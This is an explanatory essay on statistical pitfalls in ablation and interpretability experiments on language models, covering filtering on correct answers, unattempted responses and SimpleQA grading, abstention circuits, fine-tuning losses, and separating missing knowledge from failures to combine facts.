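Most interpretability experiments use greedy decoding instead of sampling. The model always outputs its most probable token, so a rerun gives the same answer almost every time. On a rerun, the model would then correctly answer all 20 questions that passed the filter, which seems to remove the problem.

But luck still plays a part, now in which of several close candidates comes first. Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 30.5% and "11" a probability of 30.0%. It answers "12" on every rerun, but the gap is less than 0.02 nats, and a change of wording or almost any ablation might reverse it. When Huang removed random sets of attention heads from GPT-2 small, the log-probability of the right word moved by 0.029 nats on average, more than this gap. If the right answer instead has 60% and its closest rival 20%, the gap is 1.1 nats, and a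 small disturbance won't close it.

On some questions the right answer is barely ahead, and on others it is barely behind. A disturbance will flip some of each. The filter removes the questions where the right answer was behind, so the researcher sees only flips from right to wrong.

These flips are common in compressed models. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely, which slightly disturbs the whole model rather than any particular ability. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared compressed models with the originals and found that many answers went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly changed. If they had tested only the questions the original model got right, every compressed model would have looked worse than it was.

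The damage also tends to be worse where the gaps are small. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), which uses disagreement between compressed copies of a small model to predict its errors, cites a finding by Proskurina and colleagues that compression did disproportionate harm on examples where the full model already had low confidence. A weak model probably has low confidence in many of its correct answers.

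### Repeated baselines and control ablations

When answers are sampled, the simplest correction is to choose the questions on one run and measure the baseline on another. In the example with 100 questions, the model gets 4 of the 20 chosen questions right on the second run, so the researcher compares the ablated model with 4 out of 20 rather than 20 out of 20. Requiring several correct answers in a row excludes most questions the model got right by luck. A question it gets right 20% of the time passes three runs less than 1% of the time, while one it gets right 90% of the time passes 73% of the time. The baseline still has to come from a further run, because the model won't get all the chosen questions right again.

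With greedy decoding, the researcher has to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the order of the options. A model that always answers "A" is right only when the correct option is listed first, so requiring a correct answer with that option in each of the four positions excludes that model. Labeling the options with randomly chosen letters is a harder test, as Qwen's drop from 100% to 52% on the color questions suggests.

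Small technical changes can serve as a baseline too. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on shrinking a small decision-making model, Blagojevich and Sunderland counted how many decisions changed when they switched software, restarted it or batched the inputs differently. They then reported only the changes from compression beyond that number. An ablation study could do the same. If 3% of answers change after a restart, an ablation that changes 4% has had very little effect.

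These reruns disturb the model much less than an ablation does, so they can't show how many close calls an ablation would flip. Measuring that requires a control ablation on the same filtered questions. If both the real ablation and the control redraw all the guesses in the 31% model, the real one destroys 75% of the surviving answers and the control destroys 56%. The 19-point difference is exactly what the real ablation would have destroyed if it had left the guesses alone. For the 85% model, the same subtraction gives 71 points.

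Nineteen per cent of 31 answers is about 6 answers, which matches the 6 points of headroom the model had before filtering. Filtering raises the percentage, but it can't add correct answers that depend on the mechanism.

The subtraction works only if the control disturbs the guesses as much as the real ablation does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, lists choices that can change an ablation's result but that researchers often leave unstated, including the value that replaces the component's output, the set of inputs that supplies the replacement values, and the measure of performance. A control should match the real ablation on all of these and on size. Otherwise the difference between their results may come from the method.

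It is better, where possible, to run both ablations on all the questions and report losses and gains separately. In the model that scores 31%, an ablation that only redraws guesses produces about 17 losses and 17 gains per 100 questions. A reader who sees both numbers will suspect noise, but the filtered result includes only the losses.

### Bridge swaps in five small models

An experiment that a researcher published on an online forum in July 2026 depends heavily on this kind of filter. It tested whether small models have the kind of internal workspace that Anthropic's researchers had described in much larger ones, where the model holds intermediate concepts and uses them in later steps. The researcher fitted a Jacobian lens to each of five models and gave them 90 two-hop questions. On the questions that a model got right, the researcher replaced the bridge with a different one, such as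 "spider" with "ant", and checked whether the model's top answer changed to match.

Two of the models were GPT-2 models from 2019, and the others were Qwen3 models from 2025. The Qwen3 models included two versions with 1.7 billion parameters, the base model and an instruction-tuned version trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Successful swaps | Exact 95% interval |
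|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 7 of 90 | 0 of 7 | 0% to 41% |
| GPT-2, 355M | 15 of 90 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 8 of 90 | 3 of 8 | 9% to 76% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 28 of 90 | 11 of 28 | 21% to 59% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B base | 37 of 90 | 18 of 37 | 32% to 66% |

This is one person's forum post and has not been peer reviewed. The author ran the computations on a desktop machine and in free cloud sessions. They wrote down the tests and thresholds before collecting most of the data, logged deviations from that plan, and warned that the counts were small. Some of the post's claims are much better supported than others.

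The difference between the two families is real. Together, the GPT-2 models had 0 successful swaps in 22 attempts, so their true success rate could be as high as about 15%. The Qwen3 models had 32 in 73. If the attempts were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. They aren't fully independent, since the models answered the same 90 questions, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

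Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference either. The larger GPT-2 model got 15 questions right and had no successful swaps, while the smallest Qwen3 model got only 8 right and had three. A split like that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The two models closest in accuracy are the smaller GPT-2 model, with 7 correct answers, and the smallest Qwen3 model, with 8. Their swap counts were 0 of 7 and 3 of 8, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.20). The author also used a looser test, in which the new answer only had to reach the model's top five. On that test the same two models scored 0 of 7 and 6 of 8, a difference that is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007).

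The post also claims that instruction tuning doesn't create the workspace. The base model supports this, because it has had no instruction tuning and its swap rate is almost certainly above 30%. The results don't establish the post's further claim that the base model's effect is the strongest of the five, because its 49% swap rate is not distinguishable from the tuned version's 39%. Detecting a 10-point difference around those rates would require about 380 correct answers from each model, which means more than 1,200 questions for the tuned version.

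The data can't establish the headline claim that modern pretraining matters and parameter count doesn't. Every Qwen3 model in the study is larger than every GPT-2 model, so a size threshold between 355 million and 600 million parameters would fit the results perfectly. The swap rate is about the same at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (38% and 39%), but with an interval from 9% to 76%, size could still have a large effect. Separating the two explanations would require testing an older model with more than a billion parameters or a modern one with fewer than 355 million.

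The author's last claim is that none of the models can report what is in its own workspace. The test checked whether the lens could find a model's answer in the middle layers before the model gave it. The lens found 2 of 54 valid answers, so the true rate is probably below 13%. But when the lens doesn't find an answer in the middle layers, the model may compute it later, which wouldn't show that the model is unable to report what is already in its workspace.

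### Why the GPT-2 swaps might have failed

Zero successes in 22 swaps could mean that GPT-2 doesn't use the bridge, or that the filter selected answers that didn't need it. The smaller model answered only 7 of 90 questions correctly, and shortcuts could account for all seven. Shortcuts are a less convincing explanation for the larger model. If six of its 15 correct answers came from shortcuts and swaps worked half the time on the other nine, the chance of no successes would be about 0.2%.

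The lens may also have failed. The author points out that it could read the bridge in 13 of the 22 cases, and that a second measure agreed with the swaps. This measure, how much of the model's activity lies along the lens's main directions, was at chance level in GPT-2 and about twice that in Qwen3. But the swaps and the second measure both rely on the same fitted lens, though the author treats them as independent. If the lens is poor on GPT-2, both will come out negative.

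There is some evidence that it is. Another forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, compared the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens on two GPT-2 models. It measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to predict. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. At the one layer where it did better, the two ranks were 220 and 221, where 0 is best. Fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. The author, a self-described beginner, had rewritten the code to run on an old computer, but checked that it gives exactly the logit lens when the matrix leaves its input unchanged.

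This evidence is indirect. A lens that predicts the next token badly might still find the right direction for a bridge, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the zero in GPT-2 is weaker evidence of a missing mechanism than it appears. A better test would repeat the swaps with logit-lens directions, or use activation patching to copy in the internal state from a question with a different bridge. Patching needs no lens. If these interventions also failed on questions where shortcuts had been ruled out, the evidence that GPT-2 lacks the mechanism would be much stronger.

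The successes in Qwen3 also need checking, because a swap can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a small part of a model's activity can change its behavior through a normally dormant pathway. A successful swap therefore shows that the model can use the bridge direction to reach an answer, but does not quite show that it normally does.

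### Comparing models on the same questions

The five models in the July study got different questions right, so their swap rates cover different sets of questions. The standard solution is a capability-matched comparison, which uses only the questions that every model answers correctly. Differences between the models then can't come from one model having an easier set.

In this study, there was no question that all five models answered correctly. If the stronger models had correctly answered every question that the weakest one did, there would have been seven shared questions. If each model's correct answers were scattered independently over the 90 questions, the expected number of shared questions would be 0.013, and a researcher who wanted 100 would have to write about 680,000 questions. Real overlap is usually between these two cases, because some questions are easier for all models.

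A shared set has selection effects even when it isn't empty. The weakest model's correct answers largely determine which questions are in it, so the stronger models are tested on their easiest questions, possibly ones they answer from memory in a single step. The weaker model is also more likely to have answered a shared question correctly by luck, so it will get more of the shared questions wrong under any disturbance. Each model therefore needs its own repeated baseline and its own control ablation on the shared set.

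When no question is answered correctly by every model, the obvious next step is to compare two models at a time. The two 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models got 28 and 37 questions right, and may well have enough of those questions in common for a comparison. The researcher could then look at the shared questions on which a swap worked in one model but not in the other. It is easier to match models by overall accuracy, as with the two that got 7 and 8 right, but models with equal scores may have answered questions of different difficulty.

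Writing new questions usually helps more than using new statistics. A researcher can write simpler two-hop questions about very familiar facts, screen them on the weakest model, and then check the ones it answers correctly for shortcuts. The screening run should be separate from the run that supplies the baseline.

The researcher could also drop the filter and use a continuous measure on all 90 questions. For each swap, they would record how much the log-probability of the answer that fits the new bridge rose relative to that of the original answer, even if neither ranked first. Every model would then be tested on the same questions, including those it got wrong. But when a model lacks one of the facts a question requires, the swap has nothing to act on, and including such questions in the average will make the model's mechanism look weaker than it is.

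## Questions the model does not attempt

The calculations so far have treated every answer as right or wrong. Some responses contain nothing to grade, so their questions count as unattempted. An ablation can change how many questions a model attempts, which changes its score even if it could answer the same questions as before.

### Ways to give no answer

A model can decline a question ("I don't know"). In a conversation, it can withdraw an earlier answer without offering another. It can use up its token limit before it reaches an answer, or get stuck repeating a phrase until it hits that limit. It can also answer in a form that the grading program can't read, for example by writing out an option's text when the program looks for a letter.

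If a researcher records all of these as wrong answers, a change in formatting looks the same as a lost ability. It is better to record each one separately, because each needs a different follow-up.

| What happened | How to record it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined | Declined | Whether it answers correctly when the prompt requires an answer |
| It withdrew an answer | Withdrawn, not switched to a wrong answer | Whether the first answer was right |
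| It ran out of length | Cut off, with the token limit | Whether a longer limit produces an answer |
| It looped | Looped | Whether the intact model also loops in the same software |
| The grader couldn't read the answer | Unreadable, until someone reads it | Whether the answer was right, wrong or missing |

Withdrawn answers need their own category because counting them as switches to a wrong answer can reverse a comparison. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, when they tested how models respond to users who object. Their language-model grader's "unclear" category was also unreliable. In a sample, a human found a plainly correct answer in seven of the 12 responses it had marked as unclear.

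Repetition loops can come from the software rather than the ablation. Aamir and Bin Adil got loops from Llama-3.1-8B more often when they generated text with the kind of software that allows ablations than when they ran the same weights in ordinary software. The baseline therefore has to be run in the same software, with the ablation switched off.

### The three grades of SimpleQA

For a headline result, researchers usually group all these cases as "not attempted". The convention comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. It is not attempted if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor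 contradicts it. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and advice to look it up online counts as not attempted.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions and kept the three grades. To find weak points in the grading, they had the grading model mark each response ten times, and then they read the responses whose marks varied most. Some of the disagreements were about whether the tested model had attempted the question, for instance when it claimed that the information didn't exist. Under their revised instructions, a response that lists several candidates counts as an attempt only if it settles on one. Otherwise a model could list guesses until one was right.

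Researchers still use the three grades in 2026, but they define them differently. Under the instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), an empty answer counts as not attempted and a random guess counts as an attempt. Under the instructions in *Cortex* (2026), a vague answer counts as not attempted but an incomplete one counts as incorrect. Under the original definition, an incomplete answer that contradicts nothing would count as not attempted. Attempt rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. An ablation study has to use the same grading instructions for both conditions.

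### Overall accuracy is a product

Suppose a model gets C questions right and W wrong and leaves U unattempted, out of N = C + W + U. Three measures follow:

overall accuracy = C / N

accuracy on attempts = C / (C + W)

attempt rate = (C + W) / N

Overall accuracy, C / N, equals accuracy on attempts, C / (C + W), times the attempt rate, (C + W) / N. This gives a quick check on published figures. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 38.2% right overall and 38.0% on attempts, which would require an attempt rate above 100%. Since the model left 1.0% unattempted, its accuracy on attempts should be about 38.6%.

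Two models can have the same overall accuracy but attempt very different shares of the questions. In results published by Haas and colleagues in 2025, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both answered 10.2% of all questions correctly. GPT-5 Nano attempted 42.2% of the questions and got 24.2% of those right, while Flash Lite attempted 84.0% and got 12.1% of those right. These figures don't show which model knows more, because GPT-5 Nano might have answered some of the skipped questions correctly if it had guessed.

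An ablation can create the same kind of difference within one model. Suppose a researcher asks the model 200 questions before and after an ablation and gets these results.

| | Correct | Wrong | Unattempted | Overall accuracy | Attempt rate | Accuracy on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 60 | 80 | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| After | 70 | 110 | 20 | 35% | 90% | 39% |

Ablating the component raised overall accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy on attempted questions by 11, but it may have changed only the model's willingness to guess. The ablated model may have answered the original 120 questions exactly as before and guessed on 60 more, getting 10 right and 50 wrong. Both accuracy changes could therefore occur even if the component neither held the model back nor helped it answer correctly.

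Combining the measures into one number doesn't resolve this. Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempts. Here it falls from 37.5% to 36.8%, so the ablation appears to have done almost nothing. They also suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. The ablation added 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so it looks helpful if the penalty is below 0.2 points and harmful if it is above. Choosing a penalty can help someone decide whether to deploy a model, but it can't show what the component does.

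Extra guesses matter more on multiple-choice tests. If the 80 unattempted questions had four options each, guessing on all of them would add about 20 correct answers, or 10 points of overall accuracy, which is enough to hide a real 10-point loss on the other questions. The headroom formula also fails here, because a model that declines instead of guessing can score below the guess rate.

### Comparing the same questions

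Accuracy on attempted questions is a fair comparison only if the model attempts the same questions before and after an ablation. Models tend to skip questions they are less likely to get right. Wei and colleagues found that models were more accurate on questions where they stated higher confidence, although they were overconfident throughout. An ablation that makes a model attempt more questions therefore lowers its average accuracy by adding harder questions. An ablation that makes it decline nearly every question can raise the average, because only the easiest questions remain.

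The remedy starts with following each question from one condition to the other. One possible breakdown of the 200 questions is this:

| Before ablation | Correct after | Wrong after | Unattempted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (60) | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong (60) | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Unattempted (80) | 20 | 50 | 10 |

The model attempted 110 questions both before and after the ablation. It got 55 of them right before and 50 after, so its accuracy on these questions fell from 50% to about 45%. That is less than half of the apparent 11-point drop. Ten answers went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so even this smaller drop could be noise.

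The shared set is also biased, because the ablation affects which questions are in it. Suppose an ablation removes some facts and the model then declines the questions that need them. Those questions drop out of the shared set, and accuracy on the rest looks unchanged.

To bound the effect of the unattempted questions, the researcher calculates accuracy over all 200 questions twice, first counting every unattempted question as wrong, then counting every one as right. Accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 70% before the ablation and from 35% to 45% after it. The true change is therefore between a loss of 35 percentage points and a gain of 15, a range too wide to show whether the ablation lowered or raised accuracy.

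The bounds are much tighter for the 120 questions that the model attempted before the ablation. It got 60 of those right at first. Afterwards it got 50 right and left 10 unattempted, so its accuracy would have been between 42% and 50% if it had attempted them all. The ablation therefore lowered accuracy by between 0 and about 8 points on these questions. The ablation can't influence which questions are in this set. The set also includes questions that the model first got wrong, so a lucky change can still show up as a gain.

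A more direct remedy is to force the model to answer. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to the option letters, even when it would have declined to answer. This gives every question an answer, but forced answers may depend on different components from the model's ordinary answers.

### Ablating the decision to answer

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the components that influence whether a model answers or declines. It tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions were about things nobody knows, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some needed several facts but lacked a document that supplied one of them.

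For each question, they took the highest score a model gave to any first token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score it gave to any that would begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear". A positive difference meant that the model was about to answer. The sign of the difference agreed with the full response in 97.6% of cases.

They then attached gates to between 72 and 87 promising components in each model. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a component's output. They froze the model's own parameters and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They continued this training in two versions, one with a pressure that pushed all gates open and one with a pressure that pushed them closed. They called a component abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open, and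 commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close. Gates on irrelevant components followed the pressure both times. They required a component to get the same label in at least eight of ten runs from different random starting points.

The resulting circuits contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's components. Gemma 3 4B had the largest share, with 15 components that promote abstention and 21 that promote commitment. The table shows the percentage of all 1,500 test questions on which removing each group changed the decision, for the five smallest models.

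| Model | Abstention group removed: now answers | Abstention group removed: now declines | Commitment group removed: now answers | Commitment group removed: now declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 6.6 | 9.5 | 45.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.7 | 17.9 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.9 | 2.3 | 59.7 | 0.1 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 8.1 | 2.3 | 52.7 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 mini | 44.8 | 0.4 | 44.9 | 0.1 |
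| Mean of all ten models | 17.1 | 7.8 | 31.7 | 3.4 |

Removing the abstention group made models answer more often on average, as the group's name suggests, but only because of Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini. Without those two, the averages are 9.2% and 9.5%, so the other eight models changed about equally in both directions.

Removing the commitment group made nine of the ten models answer more often, the opposite of what the group's name suggests. Only Gemma 3 4B declined more often. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the group mainly separates answerable from unanswerable questions. They measured this separation as the chance that a random answerable question has a higher margin than a random unanswerable one. That chance fell by 0.17 on average when they removed the commitment group, compared with 0.069 for random groups of the same size and 0.03 for the abstention group.

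The labels can also mislead. A component that pushes towards answering on every question still counts as abstention-promoting if it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones, even though removing it can make the model decline more.

The attempt rate can stay nearly the same even when a model attempts different questions. Removing Gemma 3 4B's abstention group changed the model's decision to attempt or abstain on 37.6% of the questions, but the changes nearly cancelled, and the attempt rate rose by only 1.8 points. Comparing accuracy on attempts before and after the removal would therefore compare two quite different sets of questions.

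The study is good evidence that an ablation can change willingness to answer, because a model that starts answering questions that have no answer hasn't gained an ability. When Nguyen and colleagues tripled the outputs of the abstention group instead of removing it, the share of answerable questions that the models declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5% on average. On an ordinary test, this could lower overall accuracy by up to 9.5 points even if the models still had every fact they needed.

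However, the study recorded only whether the models answered or declined, not whether their answers after an ablation were right. It therefore doesn't establish that the ability stayed intact. Testing that would require grading the answers to answerable questions that a model attempted both before and after the ablation.

### Lost answers after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can cause the same problem on a larger scale. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 9,963 examples that Claude Opus had written from a philosophical perspective centered on impermanence. They tested the result on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. They also trained a second version on the same examples, mixed from the start with 2,956 of Qwen's own responses to generic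 prompts. In the table, the attempt rate is the share of responses with a readable final answer, and the last column is overall accuracy divided by that rate.

| Fine-tuning | Overall accuracy | Attempt rate | Accuracy on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 70% | about 98% | 71% |
| Philosophy examples | 50.5% | about 71% | 71% |
| Philosophy examples and Qwen's own responses | 65.2% | about 96% | 68% |

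When de la Fuente and Conmy compared the two models on the questions that the fine-tuned model finished, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. Missing answers therefore don't explain the whole 20-point loss, even though accuracy on attempts stayed at 71% in the first two rows. The questions that the fine-tuned model failed to finish were also harder for the original model, so the finished ones were easier than average, and the original model scored above 71% on them.

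The paper doesn't report how much of the loss came from each source, but the totals give a rough estimate. The fine-tuned model left about 29% of the questions unfinished. If the original model got half of those right, the missing answers account for 14.5 of the roughly 20 points lost. They account for most of the loss if the original model got more than about 34% of the unfinished questions right. That is likely for a model with 70% accuracy overall, though these questions were harder than average.

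In the third row, accuracy on attempts is misleading in the other direction. Mixing in Qwen's own responses raised overall accuracy by almost 15 points, but accuracy on attempts fell from 71% to 68%, probably because the model was now finishing harder questions. Another pair of runs compared Qwen's own responses with responses Claude Sonnet wrote to the same prompts. The version with Sonnet's responses got 38.9% right overall and finished 52.5% of its answers, while the version with Qwen's got 71.7% right and finished 99.0%. Accuracy on attempts would rank the Sonnet version slightly higher, at 74% against 72%. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gaps in attempt rate are large.

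A longer token limit probably wouldn't have recovered the missing answers. de la Fuente and Conmy located the first readable answer in each response and calculated what accuracy would have been under shorter limits. The fine-tuned models' accuracy stopped rising well before the actual limit of 20,000 tokens, while the original model's kept rising. When the fine-tuned models did answer, they answered quickly. A much shorter limit would have cut off the original model's normal reasoning and made the fine-tuning look less harmful than it was.

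The loss on finished questions is a separate problem, because those answers are wrong rather than missing. The grades don't show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use one it had.

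## Errors caused by missing knowledge

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of the country where the composer Jean Sibelius was born, and it answers "Stockholm". The answer is a knowledge error if the model is missing either fact it needs, that Sibelius was born in Finland or that Helsinki is Finland's capital. If the model knows both facts but fails to combine them, the answer is a use error.

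An ablation can't remove a fact the model never had. An error caused by a missing fact also gives no evidence of whether the mechanism that would have used the fact works well, works badly or doesn't exist, because the answer would be wrong in every case.

### Counting the eligible questions

Suppose the researcher asks the model 100 two-hop questions and also tests the model on each fact behind them. A question is eligible if the model has both of its facts.

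| | Questions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has both facts | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Model lacks at least one | 65 | 0 | 65 |

The 65 ineligible questions provide no information about chaining, and the 20 wrong answers on eligible questions are use errors. An ablation that destroys chaining can lower overall accuracy by only 15 points, but it lowers accuracy on the eligible questions from 43% to zero. Restricting the analysis to eligible questions adds no evidence, because the ablation breaks the same 15 answers either way, but it shows more accurately how often the model chains facts when it has them, which is 43% of the time.

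This matters most when comparing models. If a larger model knows both facts for 70 of the questions and answers 30 of those correctly, its accuracy is double that of the first model, but only because it knows more facts. Like the first model, it chains the facts in 43% of the questions where it knows both.

This selection keeps the use errors, which filtering on correct final answers would remove, so an intervention can correct wrong answers as well as spoil right ones. If strengthening the "Finland" direction makes the model answer "Helsinki", the original error probably came from a weak or missing bridge.

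The ineligible questions can be used to estimate how many correct answers came from guessing or shortcuts. Suppose the model had answered 6 of those 65 correctly. It must have guessed or taken a shortcut on those 6, and at the same rate, about 3 of the 15 correct answers on eligible questions would also have come from guessing or shortcuts.

The researcher also has to retest the model's recall of the individual facts under the ablation. Suppose the ablation reduces the number of correct answers from 15 to 9 out of 35 eligible questions, but for five of the six lost answers, the model can also no longer recall one of the two facts required. The ablation then mostly damaged recall, and only one of the six lost answers is evidence about chaining.

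### Asking for each fact

The obvious way to check whether a model knows a fact is to ask for it. The researcher should ask for each fact in a separate run, because an earlier answer left in the prompt would give the model the bridge between the facts.

This test can overcount or undercount the facts a model knows. A model that answers "English" to every question about a country's language will appear to know many facts it doesn't. A model can also fail to give a fact it knows because of the question's wording or the answer format. If the test misses one known fact in ten, it finds both facts for only about 28 of the 35 eligible questions.

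Asking a question repeatedly gives a firmer label of whether a model knows the answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each model every trivia question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They treated a fact as missing if the right answer never appeared and as known if it appeared every time, and they set aside the cases in between.

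They then asked the known questions again with a different prompt. Between 4% and 24% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, prompt and question set. The error rate was highest when the prompt contained other questions with false answers, but errors occurred even when the prompt told the model to be factual and precise. Llama-3.1-8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with that instruction it switched to the Arctic fox. Besides adding the instruction, the new prompt had one worked example instead of three.

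Some of these errors would have occurred even if the prompt had stayed the same, since a model can pass six tries at a question partly by luck. The label "missing" is no more reliable, because a model with a 20% chance of answering correctly on each try fails all six about 26% of the time.

Simhi and colleagues also found that asking the model to be accurate corrected 9% to 51% of its errors on known facts, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of its errors on missing facts. Part of this difference comes from how the facts were labelled, because known facts were by definition ones that the model produced easily under some prompt.

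### Facts that a model has but doesn't produce

A model may hold a fact that it almost never outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts by testing how well a model can rank candidate answers. For each question they paired every correct candidate with every wrong one and calculated

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives an answer, or from a probe on its internal states. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, presumably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The two correct and four wrong candidates formed eight pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking by the answers' probabilities put the correct answer first in three pairs (K = 0.375), while the probe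 did so in all eight (K = 1).

On about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, K was on average 40% higher when measured with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. On about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. So a model's failure to give an answer, even over many tries, doesn't prove that it lacks the fact.

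Some of these cases could be luck. If the 1,000 samples contained only ten different wrong answers, a random ranking would have a 1 in 11 chance of putting the right answer first. A model can also recognise a fact without being able to use it. Its internal states may favour "Volvo Buses" when someone supplies that name, but it may still be unable to retrieve the name in the middle of a two-hop question.

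In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of prompt instead of using probes. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it. Two questions ran in the article's direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two ran in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). A model passed a question if it got more than half of its gradable answers right across eight samples.

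In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning. So a strong model's factual errors are mostly failures of recall, while a model of about 4 billion parameters probably lacks many of the facts.

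The definitions exaggerate the gap between stored and known facts. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it would appear to have stored 96% of the facts but to know only 41%. The chances aren't independent in practice, so the distortion is smaller. It can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts on the article-direction questions alone.

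GPT-5's rate on the reversed questions was 74%. Most of the 13 models showed a similar gap, but it disappeared when they could choose from four options. So a researcher should ask for a fact in the direction that the two-hop question needs, and without options if the two-hop question has none. When models trained to reason could reason in writing, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. A fact that a model recalls only after reasoning therefore shouldn't count as available in an ablation experiment that requires an immediate answer.

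No single test settles whether a model knows both facts needed to answer a question, so it makes sense to report a strict and a lenient count of the questions for which it does. If the model reliably produces both facts for 35 questions, passes a more lenient test for 50, and answers 15 correctly, its chaining rate is between 30% (15 of 50) and 43% (15 of 35).

### Supplying the fact in the prompt

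A researcher can also put both facts in the prompt and repeat the two-hop question. If the model still fails, missing knowledge can't be the only problem. For example, the models with up to 8 billion parameters that couldn't match birth years across seven short sentences had all the information they needed in the text.

Success is harder to interpret, because the model may copy the answer from its prompt. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) placed a true or false statement among unrelated ones and asked about it. Pythia-2.8B couldn't give 16 facts without help, but it answered all 16 correctly when a 31-line text contained them. It also repeated a planted falsehood in 264 of 279 tests on facts it had answered correctly without the text.

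When the prompt states a fact, a right answer is no evidence that the model already knew the fact and only needed a reminder. Ablations on such prompts test how the model combines facts it has just read, and it may use a different mechanism to combine facts stored in its parameters.

The tendency to copy also depends on the kind of model. Mamba-2.8B, which was trained on the same text but has no attention blocks, repeated the falsehood in 210 of the same 279 tests.

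### Clinical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a large gap between what a model represents and what it does. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked it to recommend an action if it found a hazard. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases to contain one. A program searched the responses for phrases such as "call 911" and found them in 65 of those 144 cases, a sensitivity of 0.451. A probe on the model's internal states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, which means a random hazardous case had a 98.2% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one.

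The first parser created about half of the 79 apparent missed hazards. Most of the 79 had appeared to be use errors. The parser recognised "call your doctor" but missed advice addressed to a care coordinator, such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. A better parser raised sensitivity from 0.451 to 0.729 and left 39 missed hazards.

Basu and colleagues subtract sensitivity from AUROC to get a gap of 53 points, or 25 with the better parser. But these metrics measure different things, so their difference has no clear meaning. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly, while the model's responses were correct in about 70% of cases when scored with the original parser.

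The probe's score was already 0.96 at the first layer tested, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that the vocabulary of the cases reveals most of the answer. The source of each case is also a clue. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that used only the source would reach an AUROC of 0.83 without any medical knowledge. Testing the probe on the physician's cases alone would remove that clue.

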